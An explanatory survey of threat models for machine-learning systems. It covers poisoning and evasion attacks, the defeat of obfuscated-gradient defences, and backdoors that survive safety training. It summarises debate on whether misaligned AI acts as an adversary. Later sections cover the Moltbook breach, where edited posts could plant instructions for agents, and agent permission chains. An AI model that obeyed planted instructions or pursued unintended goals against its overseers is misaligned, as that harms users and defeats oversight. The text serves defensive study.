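- *Security violation.* An integrity attack gets something harmful accepted. An availability attack causes so many errors, of both kinds, that the system becomes useless.
- *Specificity.* A targeted attack concerns one input or a few, and an indiscriminate attack any that will serve. This is a matter of degree.

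Their own example was a detector for network intrusions. For a spam filter, the combinations look like this:

| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| **Causative, targeted** | Train the filter to accept one particular advertisement | Train it to block one company's mail |
| **Causative, indiscriminate** | Train it to accept some spam, no matter which | Train it to block so much real mail that its owner turns it off |
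| **Exploratory, targeted** | Find a wording that gets one particular advertisement through | Find harmless phrases that get one company's mail blocked |
| **Exploratory, indiscriminate** | Find any spam that gets through | Find harmless phrases that get anyone's mail blocked |

Suppose the filter retrains every night on the messages its users have marked. An attacker sends junk full of words such as "invoice", "meeting" and "attached". Users mark it as spam, so the filter raises the weights of those words and starts blocking real invoices. Nobody has broken an access rule, since anyone may send mail and users may mark it as they like. As with Habitat's crystal balls, the harm comes from a series of permitted steps. In 2010 Barreno, Nelson and colleagues used the same classification to guide attacks on SpamBayes, a popular statistical spam filter.

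The 2006 paper also calculates how much data one causative attack would need. The target is a simple detector that represents each network event as a point, averages N past events, and accepts any new event within a distance R of the average. It then adds the accepted event to its training data and recalculates the average. To get the detector to accept an intrusion that lies farther than R from the average, the attacker sends a stream of events at the edge of the accepted region, on the side nearest the intrusion.

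The k-th of these events moves the average by R/(N + k). The steps shrink because each new event counts for less among all the others. Together, M events move the average by less than R × ln((N + M)/N), so moving it by D times the radius requires

M ≥ N(e^D − 1).

If the detector starts with 1,000 events, an attacker needs at least 1,700 or so to move the average by one radius, and about 19,000 to move it by three. This exponential growth in the number of events favours the defender. But the calculation assumes that the attacker sends every event during the attack, and Barreno and colleagues chose the detector because it was simple enough to analyse, not for practical use. A detector that never retrained would be immune to this attack but would fail to follow changes in legitimate traffic.

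### The bounded attacker

From 2013, much of the research focused on exploratory integrity attacks against image classifiers. Christian Szegedy and colleagues had found that they could make a neural network misclassify an image it had classified correctly by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example.

To compare defences, they needed a precise limit on what the attacker may change. Let x be the list of pixel values in an image, each between 0 and 1, and y its correct label. Let f(x) be the classifier's answer and L its loss, a number that is larger the more wrong the classifier is. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, chosen to

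maximise L(x + δ, y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i.

The attack succeeds if f(x + δ) ≠ y. A common value of ε is 0.031, or 8 of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. Here ε limits the ℓ∞ norm of δ, but other versions limit the total size of the change. The defence's score is the share of test images that it classifies correctly under attack.

A linear classifier shows why such small changes can matter. It multiplies each input by a weight wᵢ, adds up the results, and decides according to whether the total is above or below zero. The perturbation changes the total by

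Σ wᵢδᵢ ≤ ε Σ |wᵢ|.

The attacker reaches this maximum by adding ε to every input with a positive weight and subtracting ε from every input with a negative weight. With 1,000 weights of size 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the total moves by 0.1 × 1,000 × 0.01 = 1.0, although each input changes by only 0.1. An image that scored −0.5 now scores +0.5 and gets the opposite label. If the attacker chose each direction at random, most of the changes would cancel out and the total would typically move by only about 0.03. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that neural networks, though not linear, behave in a largely linear way, and that this is why adversarial examples exist.

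### Why the early defences failed

The standard attack computes a gradient, which shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the classifier's loss. It changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the loss, then repeats the process many times. Many defences obfuscated this gradient, making it useless to the attacker, but left in place the errors it would have led to. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations that were meant to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network, excluding two that came with mathematical proofs. Seven of the nine depended on obfuscated gradients. The paper's new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly, within the limits that each defence's designers had set.

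One of the seven, thermometer encoding, turns each pixel value into a row of digits. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged and occasionally flips a digit, so the attack has no gradient to follow. Athalye and colleagues kept the real encoding when computing the classifier's answer but substituted a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, and the approximate gradient was good enough for the attack to work. Against defences that altered the image at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

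| Defence | Accuracy under attack, as its designers reported | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding plus adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Resizing and padding the image at random | 33% | 0% |
| Rebuilding the image from patches of clean ones, and similar transformations | over 60% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which swaps the image for a more probable one nearby | 46% | 9% |

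The rows use different image collections and limits, so they are little help in judging which defence was best. In every case, the designers tested against weaker attacks than the ones that followed. Those who proposed random resizing had considered an attack over many more random choices but dismissed it as "computationally impossible".

Adversarial training survived. Aleksander Madry and colleagues had trained a network on the worst perturbations they could find, choosing its weights θ to

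minimise over θ the average of [ max L(x + δ, y; θ) over all allowed δ ].

Athalye and colleagues could not push the accuracy of adversarial training below what its designers had reported. Even so, the trained network classified only 47% of attacked images correctly when the attack could change each pixel by up to 3.1% of its range (ε = 0.031). The test used a collection of small photographs, and an ordinary network classifies 95% of them correctly when they are unaltered. Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training lowered accuracy under attack.

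Athalye and colleagues concluded that designers must test a defence with an adaptive attack, one built after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. This is an old rule in computer security. Saltzer and Schroeder listed "open design" among their eight principles, meaning that a mechanism should not depend on attackers' ignorance of it. Barreno and colleagues assumed in 2006 that the attacker knows the learning algorithm. Slowing attacks down does not help either, because a classifier that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second.

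Adaptive testing has the same limitation as the tiger teams of the 1970s, in that a failed attack proves little. Finding the worst perturbation exactly is computationally intractable in general, so a defence's score depends on how well its testers searched, and the true figure may be lower. Athalye and colleagues therefore listed five warning signs that a search has gone wrong:

- An attack that takes a single step does better than one that takes many.
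- An attacker who cannot see inside the network does better than one who can.
- An attack with no limit on the changes still fails on some images.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- Allowing larger changes does not make the attack more successful.

They warned that the list might not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) complained in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that other researchers had nonetheless begun to treat a clean result as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic and colleagues pointed out that some defences that rely on obfuscated gradients do not show the five signs.

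The problem outlasted these defences and returned with language models. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a reference work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), observe that new defences often look very powerful and then quickly fail against attacks their designers had not foreseen. They attribute this partly to the time and effort needed to attack one's own work properly.

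### Who would attack this way?

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) doubted that real systems would face anyone like the bounded attacker. More than fifty papers had used roughly the same rules, many citing security as the reason. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a product or service whose attacker would have to make changes nobody could notice, but found no compelling example.

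Real attackers have more freedom. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing matches crop the picture or film a television screen to evade copyright-detection software, and their viewers tolerate the poorer picture. Spammers compose images from scratch, so they have no original to match. The most common example in the papers was a stop sign subtly altered to fool a self-driving car, but a vandal could cover the sign with a bag or knock it down. The car must handle missing signs anyway, because wind also knocks them down.

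The limit on each pixel is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is barely visible but changes many pixel values by far more than ε.

To show what the rules missed, Gilmer and colleagues tested the Madry team's network for recognising handwritten digits, which nobody had yet broken under its own rules. They drew a line across each digit at a random angle, leaving the digit legible. The median number of tries before the network made a mistake was six, and the attack needed no knowledge of the network's internals. When they altered background pixels with no limit on the size of the change, the network got every image wrong.

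An attacker may not need to alter an input to fool a classifier. In a test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. Many defences against altered images made the classifier less accurate on ordinary ones, which makes this attack easier.

The case for the bounded attacker is that it is a minimal test. An attacker who may make any change can also make tiny ones, so a classifier that fails against the bounded attacker will also fail against the freer one. A change too small to alter what a picture shows also leaves the correct label the same, so nobody has to relabel millions of altered images. Goodfellow and colleagues had proposed the test in 2014 as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, hoping that its solution would carry over to harder problems.

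Goodfellow also co-wrote the 2018 critique but dissented from part of it. In his view, security depends less on the total number of errors than on how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. An ordinary classifier may make few mistakes on test images and still fail almost every time against a simple gradient attack. How much ordinary accuracy to give up for protection then depends on how often attackers will be present. In one comparison the paper reproduces, one robust model was a better choice than an undefended one only if attackers using the specified method would be present at least 7.1% of the time.

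The bounded attacker is a minimal test. Failing it is a good reason to reject a defence, so the failures of 2018 were real, but passing it is a much weaker reason to accept one. The hope that solutions would carry over to other threat models had not come true by 2018, when Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, reported that the best solutions essentially trained on the test itself and did not seem to transfer.

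### Flaws that nobody can point to

When Tymshare's compiler overwrote the billing file, Hardy could identify the request that did it and the licence that allowed it. The remedies he considered had drawbacks, but each changed a particular part of the system. In the linear classifier above, the error is spread across all 1,000 weights, each of which contributes 0.001 to the attacker's total of 1.0. Setting one weight to zero would reduce the total only to 0.999, and would also remove whatever that weight contributed to correct answers.

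Adding an adversarial example to the training data with its correct label may fix that one input, but the attacker can search again from another image. Adversarial training does this systematically, yet the Madry network trained this way was still wrong on more than half of the attacked photographs. Retraining also changes the classifier's behaviour on inputs that were never a problem, so the engineers have to test everything again. Vassilev and colleagues write that systems optimised for accuracy alone tend to be less robust, while those optimised for robustness may be less accurate.

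Deliberate sabotage is also harder to find in a trained model than in open-source software. A programmer can inspect the software's code for a trap door, but a company that downloads a model may have no comparable way to inspect its weights. Vassilev and colleagues cite evidence that a planted behaviour can survive later safety training, and a theoretical result that some are undetectable.

The contrast is not absolute, because when a learned flaw comes from a known batch of bad training data, engineers can remove the batch and retrain. Learning is also not the only source of the difficulty. As Gilmer and colleagues point out, an attacker can also fool a hand-written classifier or a person. Tymshare knew which files a customer should not be able to overwrite, but nobody has written down which arrangements of pixels show a cat, so there is no specification to check a classifier against, whether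 it was learned or written by hand.

### NIST's taxonomy

NIST published a new edition of its taxonomy in March 2025, with contributors from the US and UK government institutes for AI safety and security. It covers predictive AI, such as classifiers, and generative AI, such as chatbots. For predictive AI, it sorts attacks by when they happen and by what the attacker wants, controls and knows.

Much of Barreno's scheme is still in use under other names. Causative attacks are now called poisoning, and exploratory integrity attacks are called evasion. The largest addition is a third kind of violation, the compromise of privacy. An attacker who can only query a model may be able to work out whether a particular person's record was in its training data, reconstruct parts of that data, or copy the model. Barreno and colleagues mentioned that a classifier's decision boundary might reveal confidential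 training data, but left this out of their table.

| Attacker's goal | Examples for predictive AI | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Poisoning that ruins accuracy | Control of some training data or of the model |
| Availability | Queries that use excessive time or energy | Ability to send queries |
| Integrity | Evasion, including the bounded attacker | Control of the inputs |
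| Integrity | A backdoor, where a planted pattern triggers a chosen error | Usually control of both training data and inputs |
| Privacy | Recovering training data or copying the model | Ability to send queries |

For generative AI, the taxonomy adds misuse, in which someone gets around developers' restrictions on harmful output. It also covers attacks through the material a model processes, and briefly discusses AI agents.

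Machine learning offers much less assurance of security than cryptography. Vassilev and colleagues note that designers can often prove a cryptographic algorithm secure under stated conditions, whereas the machine-learning algorithms in wide use have no comparable proofs. Most defences are in use because they seem to work. The taxonomy leaves conventional attacks on the computers that run AI systems to existing security taxonomies, and it omits flaws that cause trouble without an attacker, such as inaccuracy.

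### When there is no outside attacker

That last exclusion covers one of the main worries about advanced AI, that training might produce a system with goals its developers did not intend. Developers writing a threat model for this case know what they want to protect, but it is less clear who the attacker is.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued through a fictional security professional in MIRI's dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) that the habits of security work still apply. A program that reads one kilobyte of input has about 10^2400 possible inputs. If 10^100 of them made the program misbehave, testing a billion random inputs every second would not turup one of them before the end of the universe, but someone who understood the program might construct one. On this account, security is hard because a process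 selects for the rare failures, and that process need not be a hostile person. The linear classifier shows the same gap on a small scale, since random changes produce a shift of 0.03 and chosen changes produce a shift of 1.0.

Yudkowsky also distinguished two ways of responding. "Ordinary paranoia" means imagining an attack and blocking it. A programmer who fears that someone will read the password file might encrypt it and hide the key. A better design does not assume that the file will stay secret. It stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled form that lets the computer check a password but not recover it, so a thief who reads the file still cannot log in.

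The dialogue applies this to a future AI system that might improve itself overnight. Yudkowsky would have the system suspend itself after a set amount of improvement and wait for approval, instead of relying on developers to estimate how fast it will improve and on a person to stop it in time. Suspension is safe at any speed as long as the mechanism works. The system should also use only methods an operator has approved, in line with Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults. If a system would hurt people once it became powerful enough, Yudkowsky thinks its developers should build a different one instead of trying to keep the first one weak.

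Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, disputed the comparison in 2023. Pope argued that in computer security, a defence that stops 99% of new attacks will soon stop almost none, because attackers study it and adapt. A training algorithm does not adapt to defeat the techniques used with it, so in Pope's view a technique that gives an AI system acceptable values 99% of the time is close to a solution. People do try to trick chatbots into misbehaving, but those attempts come from users, not the chatbot.

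Pope also thought that machine learning was too unlike security for its intuitions to carry over. Engineers can swap neighbouring layers of some neural networks with little loss of performance, whereas swapping two steps of a cryptographic protocol usually ruins it. It is also easier to tell when something has broken in security than in machine learning, where experts often disagree about what a reported failure in an AI system's behaviour means.

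Pope also argued that good values do not require resistance to every possible input. Torture or starvation could make almost any decent person act badly, but we do not conclude that nobody is decent. Pope instead judged a person or an AI system by whether it tries to avoid the situations that would corrupt it. Pope accepted that a badly misaligned AI system would be an intelligent adversary, but held that the prospect of one does not make today's training adversarial. Pope and Yudkowsky agree that the aim should be to avoid creating such a system.

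Pope is right that a training algorithm does not plot against its users. But it does search a vast number of possible systems for one that scores well, and if some of them score well by exploiting a mistake in the scoring, the search can find them. Yudkowsky had this kind of selection in mind. The 99% figure is also less reassuring if it means that one training run in a hundred produces a system with bad values and the developers cannot tell which. But the kilobyte example assumes both the number of bad inputs and that something is looking for them. It gives no estimate of how often real training finds a harmful system, which is what Pope and Yudkowsky mainly disagree about.

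Developers can write a threat model without deciding how likely a trained system is to have bad goals. They can name the system as a possible attacker, list what it knows and which tools it can use, and ask what would happen if its goals were bad. This can't show them how likely bad goals are. Critics have continued to object to reasoning from comparisons. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) objected that a new book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares offered parables and analogies where readers would expect evidence.

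## Establishing who is acting: bots, avatars and agents, 2005–2026

A threat model can specify an attacker in advance, but a running system usually has only a login as evidence of who is acting. If someone types Alice's password, it identifies the account but not who or what is operating it, which might be Alice, a thief or a program she has left running. The password also does not show whom the operator is acting for, since Alice could be doing an errand for Bob.

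When each user of a shared computer sat at a terminal and did their own work, the account was a fair guide to the other two. There were exceptions even before online games made them common. Hardy's compiler ran on behalf of Tymshare and the customer at the same time, and the man behind LambdaMOO's Mr. Bungle later returned with a new account as Dr. Jest.

### Bots in online games

By 2005, many players were using bots, programs that play in a person's place. Some bots aimed the player's gun in shooting games, some played poker by calculating the odds, and some repeated tasks to earn game money their owners could sell for real money. Such bots break no access rule because they send the server the same requests a person would.

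*Preventing Bots from Playing Online Games* (Golle and Ducheneaut, 2005) separated two properties that a game's operator might want to enforce. Human presence means that a person supplies some of the input, and human play means that a person supplies all of it. A poker player who sits at the keyboard while a program chooses every card provides human presence but not human play. Golle and Ducheneaut thought presence was still worth enforcing, because people would presumably run far fewer bots if each one needed a person to attend it.

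The usual check that a person was present was a CAPTCHA, a test that a program can set and mark, and that most people pass but current programs fail. Reading distorted letters was the standard example. In a game, the test interrupts play, and a bot can forward it to a paid worker. Setting up such a relay costs too much for a single test, but repeated tests spread the cost. Golle and Ducheneaut suggested disguising the tests as part of the game, for example by requiring a player to name the animal in a picture to get a hunting licence. They also suggested looking at players' conversation, since no bot of the time could converse with a person for long.

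They preferred hardware. They built a prototype of a token, a tamper-proof device like a small calculator, which works as follows:

1. The token and the game server share a secret key k. For each minute t, both can calculate a short code s = E(k, t), where E is an encryption function.
2. The token's screen normally shows a random number instead of the code.
3. When the game asks for a code, the player types the random number on the token's keypad.
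4. The token then shows the current code for about a minute, and the player sends it to the server.
5. The server calculates the code for itself and compares the two.

A correct code shows that something has just pressed the keys of that particular token. Golle and Ducheneaut relied on a key-pressing machine being expensive to build and, unlike a bot, impossible to download. Relaying is also harder, because a worker who solves puzzles for thousands of anonymous customers would need to physically have all of their tokens. The token shows only that a human is present. To show that a human is playing, Golle and Ducheneaut proposed a tamper-proof joystick that authenticates every movement it sends, which suits shooting games but not poker. They reported no trial of either device with players.

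Golle and Ducheneaut also proposed making bots unprofitable. If a transfer of game money takes several days, the operator has time to detect the bot and cancel the account before its owner can cash in. Operators could also make players register in teams and punish the whole team for one member's bot, although Golle and Ducheneaut saw that a group could use this rule to victimise somebody.

They warned that the gaps in ability between people and programs, which CAPTCHAs depend on, might eventually close. Language models have since closed the gap in conversation, and software now reads distorted text well. The token does not depend on such a gap, so it would still work today, although it still could not be used to establish who chose the cards.

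### Recognising avatars by their faces

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, wanted to tell programs from one another as well as from people. In *Behavioral biometrics for verification and recognition of malicious software agents*, Yampolskiy and Govindaraju (2008) applied statistical models of behaviour that they had developed for recognising people to software agents, and reported that this was feasible. Gavrilova and Yampolskiy (2010) extended the idea to avatars in *Applying biometric principles to avatar recognition*. In *Artimetrics*, Yampolskiy and Gavrilova (2012) named the field, which "identifies, classifies, and authenticates robots, software, and virtual reality agents". They wanted methods that would work without a central authority, which they considered important for open-source and collaborative communities.

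Many of the experiments concerned avatar faces. Researchers first needed pictures. *Parameterized generation of Avatar face dataset* (Oursler, Price and Yampolskiy) described manual and automated ways of producing them from worlds such as Second Life, where users design their own avatars. Researchers then reduced each picture to a list of numbers that a program could compare.

D'Souza and Yampolskiy (2014), in *Natural vs Artificial Face Classification using Uniform Local Directional Patterns*, used texture to tell natural faces from artificial ones. For each pixel, their program measures how sharply the brightness changes in eight directions, then writes a 1 for the three strongest directions and a 0 for the other five. If the strengths are 90, 75, 60, 10, 5, 8, 20 and 30, the first three directions get a 1. Three directions can be chosen from eight in 56 ways, but the three are next to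 one another in only eight of these, as they are here, and the program groups the rest together. It then divides the picture into 25 regions and sorts each region's codes into eight bins, which gives 200 counts per face. The program treats two faces as alike if their counts are close.

D'Souza and Yampolskiy's method for telling photographs of people from pictures of avatars was right 98.55% of the time on average. A faster version that worked on shrunken pictures was right 89.55% of the time. However, each test compared 150 photographs from one collection with 150 avatars from another. The collections differed in background and lighting, so the program may partly have learned to tell the collections apart. D'Souza and Yampolskiy noted that the plain backgrounds in two of the collections produced distinct patterns.

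Matching two pictures of the same avatar is a different task. *Face recognition in the virtual world* (Yampolskiy, Klare and Jain, 2012) reported two sets of results, and *Evaluation of face recognition algorithms on avatar face datasets* gives figures for software designed for human faces.

| Test | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Commercial face recogniser, avatars generated from photographs of 725 people | 99.58% correct |
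| Second Life avatars, after a person had marked the eyes | 96.33% of true matches accepted |
| Second Life avatars, fully automatic | 86.5% of true matches accepted |
| Various human face recognisers applied to avatars | 53.57% to 79.9%, depending on the system |

The first figure is high partly because software generated those avatars from the photographs, whereas a Second Life user can look like anyone or anything. Both Second Life figures are for a false match rate of 1%. That rate would be tolerable for checking one avatar against one claimed identity, but a search for a suspect among 100,000 avatars would return about 1,000 wrong ones.

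Readers of the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog raised a more basic objection when he shared a news report about the work in *Facial Recognition of Avatars* (2012). They pointed out that a Second Life user can change avatars with one click and that programs called copybots can copy any avatar in view. A criminal could copy someone else's avatar, commit a crime with it and then discard it, leaving evidence against the wrong person. Readers also noted that anyone close enough to see an avatar already receives its owner's identifier, and that the company running Second Life could look the user up.

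The report's answer to the last point was that future worlds might run on users' own machines, with no company to ask. But such a world could use digital signatures. Each account would sign its messages with a private key, and anyone could check the signature with the matching public key. A signature shows which account is acting, or at least that the sender holds its key, more reliably than a face does. Face matching would then be useful only in a few cases, such as an investigation where the only evidence is a screenshot.

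These figures are now of historical interest because they measure how well the software of the time compared pictures. A picture is even weaker evidence of identity now that image generators can produce realistic faces on request. Avatar impersonation remains a problem. *Technologies and Security Challenges in Metaverse* (Dey, Barradas and Hakak, 2026) lists it among the threats that are becoming more common, and finds that most countermeasures to the threats it surveyed were theoretical or untested in real settings.

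### Recognising people by their movements

A person can change an avatar's face in a second, but they can't change how they swing their arms as quickly. This became relevant with virtual reality headsets, which track the wearer's head and two hand-held controllers and move the avatar to match.

Early attempts to recognise users by their behaviour were inaccurate. Al-Khazzar and Savage (2012), in *Biometric Identification in Virtual Worlds using Biometric Fusion Techniques*, compared people's interactions in a virtual environment with earlier recordings and reported an average equal error rate of up to 22.7%. The equal error rate is the error rate at the setting where a system rejects the right person as often as it accepts a wrong one.

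In *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users from Head & Hand Motion* (2023), Nair, Guo and colleagues studied players of Beat Saber, a game in which players slice flying blocks in time to music. An add-on called BeatLeader uploads players' scores with recordings of their movements, so that others can check that the scores are genuine. Its administrators supplied almost 2.7 million recordings from 55,541 players in over 40 countries. The largest earlier study of this kind involved 511 people in a laboratory.

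For every block, the researchers took the second before the cut and the second after it. In each second, they recorded the position and orientation of the head and each hand as seven numbers apiece, and summarised each number by its minimum, maximum, mean, median and standard deviation. That makes 7 × 3 × 5 = 105 values per second, or 210 for both seconds. With 22 facts about the block and the cut, each sample had 232 values.

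They trained on five minutes of play per person and tested on other sessions, almost always from different days. One classifier for all 55,541 players would have needed too much time and memory, so they trained ten, each on a tenth of the players, then reshuffled the players and trained ten more. Both sets tended to identify the right player, but their mistakes tended to differ. A final set of classifiers separated players whom the others often confused.

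| Movement used to identify the player | Correct player out of 55,541 |
|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 48.45% |
| 10 seconds | 73.20% |
| 1 minute | 92.78% |
| 100 seconds | 94.33% |

Body size explains part of this. The eight most useful values mostly reflected height and arm length. Nair and colleagues estimate that these values carry about 12 bits of information, enough to distinguish roughly 4,000 people. Picking one player from 55,541 takes almost 16 bits, so the rest had to come from how people moved. Experienced players were easier to recognise. Accuracy exceeded 99.5% for those with at least 100 recordings, perhaps because their movements had become habits.

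The results come from a single game in which everyone repeats the same action, and Nair and colleagues say it isn't clear whether the findings extend to other applications. Every player in the test was also in the training data, so the accuracy figures do not show how often the method would misidentify a new player as one from the training data. The method links a session to an account rather than a name, though one named recording would be enough to link the account to a name.

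Movement patterns that stay the same from day to day and differ between people are useful for authentication. For example, a headset could lock itself if a stranger put it on. But users can't keep their movements secret or change them as they can a password. The server needs the movements to run the world, and it forwards them to other users' computers so they can draw the avatar. Nair and colleagues deliberately used only data that a game sends to its server or to other players, who are the hardest observers to detect.

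If movement does identify people across applications, a virtual world's operator could recognise a banned user who returns under a new name, as Dr. Jest did. Anyone in an anonymous support group could also recognise a colleague's avatar. Movement does not prove who is present, though, because a cheat with a modified headset could play back someone else's recorded movements, and the study did not test imitation.

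### Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum launched in January 2026, was designed only for AI agents, which could post, comment and vote. Its operator needed to keep people from posing as agents, the reverse of the problem with game bots.

Moltbook's founder said that AI had written all of the site's code. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes finding a database key within minutes in the code that the site sent to every visitor's browser. This kind of key is normally public. It only identifies the project, as long as the database has rules that determine which rows each request may read or change. Moltbook had not set any rules, so the key gave access to the whole database. Wiz could read about 1.5 million tokens, each of which gave full control of an agent's account, along with 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Some of the conversations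 contained passwords for other companies' services.

Wiz contacted Moltbook's maintainer on the evening of 31 January. The first fix stopped outsiders from reading the most sensitive tables, but they could still change posts, as Wiz showed by editing one. The last fix came a little over three hours after the first contact. Fortune (2026) reported that by the following Thursday the site claimed more than 1.6 million agents.

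Most of this was ordinary misconfiguration. Moltbook's database granted every request that no rule forbade, which violated Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, under which a system refuses any request that no rule allows. Moltbook also stored the tokens in readable form, though it could have stored only one-way hashes of them, as careful sites do with passwords. The site did not limit how many agents one person could register, so a short program could create millions.

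The database listed about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. Wiz concluded that the forum was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". The ratio shows that the number of agents was a poor guide to the number of people involved, but not how many posts people wrote themselves or how closely they directed the agents that wrote the others.

Moltbook could not have settled that either, because it had no test of whether a poster was a machine. A person could post as an agent with a simple web request. This problem was new, and a better configuration would not have solved it. If Moltbook had set a puzzle that only an AI model could solve in time, a person could have had a model solve it and then typed the post by hand. In Golle and Ducheneaut's terms, the puzzle would establish machine presence but not machine play. A tamper-proof joystick can give some assurance that a hand moved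 it, but no comparable device can show that nobody told an agent what to write.

Letting outsiders change posts was also more serious than on an ordinary forum. Roytburg (2026), in *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook*, explains that many of the agents reading the site ran on OpenClaw, software that gave them access to their owners' files, passwords and online accounts. Someone who edited a popular post could have planted instructions for all of them. Wiz showed that an outsider could make such an edit, but did not test whether agents would follow the instructions.

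### Chains of delegation

Moltbook linked each agent to an owner, but businesses often put several agents between a person and an action. For example, Alice might ask a planning agent to arrange a trip, and that agent might pass the booking to a second agent that serves the whole company. Tallam (2026) observes in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that existing access-control software typically identifies only the most recent caller. Here, it would check the booking agent's permissions but not Alice's.

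Tallam would treat the whole chain as one composite principal. Its authority is the intersection of the unexpired permissions held along the chain, so each step can narrow that authority but never widen it.

| | Alice's calendar | Bob's calendar | Spending on travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice** | read | none | up to $2,000 |
| **Planning agent** | read | none | up to $1,000 |
| **Booking agent** | read | read | up to $5,000 |
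| **The whole chain** | read | none | up to $1,000 |

If the system checked only the booking agent's permissions, the agent could read Bob's calendar and spend $5,000 on Alice's trip, which would make it a confused deputy. Under the intersection rule, no message from Alice or the planning agent, however it is worded, can get the booking agent to do either.

The chain also has to be hard to forge. Tallam names the macaroon, a kind of digital credential, as the closest forerunner. A server makes one by computing a tag from a secret key and the credential's name. Anyone who holds the macaroon can add a restriction, such as "travel only", by computing

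new tag = H(old tag, restriction),

where H is a function that nobody can feasibly reverse. The holder passes on the restrictions and the newest tag but not the older tags. The recipient can add more restrictions but can't remove one, because that would take the tag from before it was added. The server, which has the key, recomputes the tags in order and checks the last.

The intersection rule can be too strict. In Lampson's matrix for Tymshare, Alice had no right to write to the statistics file, but the compiler did. The intersection for a compilation requested by Alice would exclude that file, so the compiler could not record its statistics. It would need a second chain starting from Tymshare and would have to use the right chain for each request. Hardy's compiler had the same problem of choosing between two sources of authority, which capabilities avoid.

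The rule also does not prevent harm from a series of permitted actions. An agent may have good reason to read a confidential report or to send email outside the company, but not to do one after the other. Tallam therefore wants the check to consider what the agent has already done in the session. The evidence so far comes from a reference implementation of only the part that makes decisions. In it, authority narrowed correctly in every trial, and each decision took less than ten microseconds. Tallam argues for the design's security properties but does not formally prove them, and leaves a test of the full system on live agents for later.

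### Permissions in combination

A delegation chain records who asked whom to act, but agents can also influence one another without a request, for instance when one writes a file that another later reads. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) argues that this makes least privilege insufficient, because someone who reviews permissions one at a time will miss what several agents can do together.

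In one of Parisel's examples, a requesting agent writes evidence to a review queue. An approving agent reads that queue and writes its decision to another queue, which controls whether the requester may open a restricted file. Each permission is reasonable, since requesters have to submit evidence and approvers have to read it, but together they let the requester influence the decision about its own access.

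To find such cases automatically, Parisel arranges a company's resources in a tree. The root has depth 0, divisions such as Operations have depth 1, and departments such as Finance and Engineering have depth 2. The distance between two resources is

d = F × 2^−(2D + 1),

where D is the depth of the lowest branch that contains both, and F is a number from 1 to 2 that rises with their sensitivity. With F = 1.75, resources in different parts of Finance are 0.055 apart, and a resource in Finance is 0.219 from one in Engineering.

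The method draws an arrow from one agent to another if two conditions hold. The first agent can write something that the second can read, or the two can exchange messages. The greatest distance between what the first may write and what the second may read must also be at least θ, a threshold the company chooses. For agents that exchange messages, the distance covers everything either may do. An agent's "effective autonomy" is everything that it, or any agent it can reach by following arrows, has permission to do. This is a union of permissions, whereas the authority of a delegation chain is an intersection. The difference resembles Miller and Shapiro's distinction between what a program has permission to do and what it can cause.

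The method reports a pair of agents in any of three situations:

- An agent can influence another agent and also approve that agent's access.
- An agent can influence whoever approves its own access.
- A path of influence connects parts of the company that are supposed to stay separate.

In the example, θ is 0.219, and the separate limit on any single agent's reach is 0.5. The requester and the approver each have a reach of 0.219, well within that limit, yet the method reports them as a pair. This gives Parisel's claim limited support, since checking the two agents together finds a problem that checking each alone misses.

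But the method reports the pair only because of two documents that play no part in the manipulation. The requester can also write a market-risk report in Finance, the approver can also read a deployment policy in Engineering, and the distance between these documents brings the pair up to the threshold. If an administrator removed the approver's access to the deployment policy, the greatest distance would fall to 0.055, the arrow would disappear, and the method would no longer report the pair, although the requester could influence the approver exactly as before. A lower threshold would catch this case but would also produce more arrows and probably more false alarms.

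False alarms are a risk at any threshold, because the method assumes that whoever can write to an agent might gain all its permissions. On a forum like Moltbook, where every agent can read what every other agent posts, a low enough threshold would lead the method to treat each agent as having the combined permissions of all. Parisel presents the method as a conservative way to choose configurations for review, not as evidence that an attack would work. The method ignores the order of events and assigns no distance between reading a file and deleting it. It has not been field-tested, and Parisel leaves the accuracy of its warnings to future work.

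The claim about permissions in combination is correct but predates AI agents. Saltzer and Schroeder's question about O'Hara already required following a chain of permissions, and businesses have long barred employees from approving payments they requested themselves. Parisel cites earlier work on such rules. Agents increase the number of paths to follow. An analyst can read an ordinary program's code and find that one of its input files affects only one figure in a report. An agent that reads the same file might do anything its permissions allow, so the analyst has to treat every shared file as a possible path.

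### Copies

These methods all assign authority and responsibility to a principal, and they work best when the principal is a single thing that lasts. Nobody can duplicate a person, and an operating system gives each running program its own number. But an AI agent consists of a model, instructions, stored notes and credentials, all of which its owner can copy.

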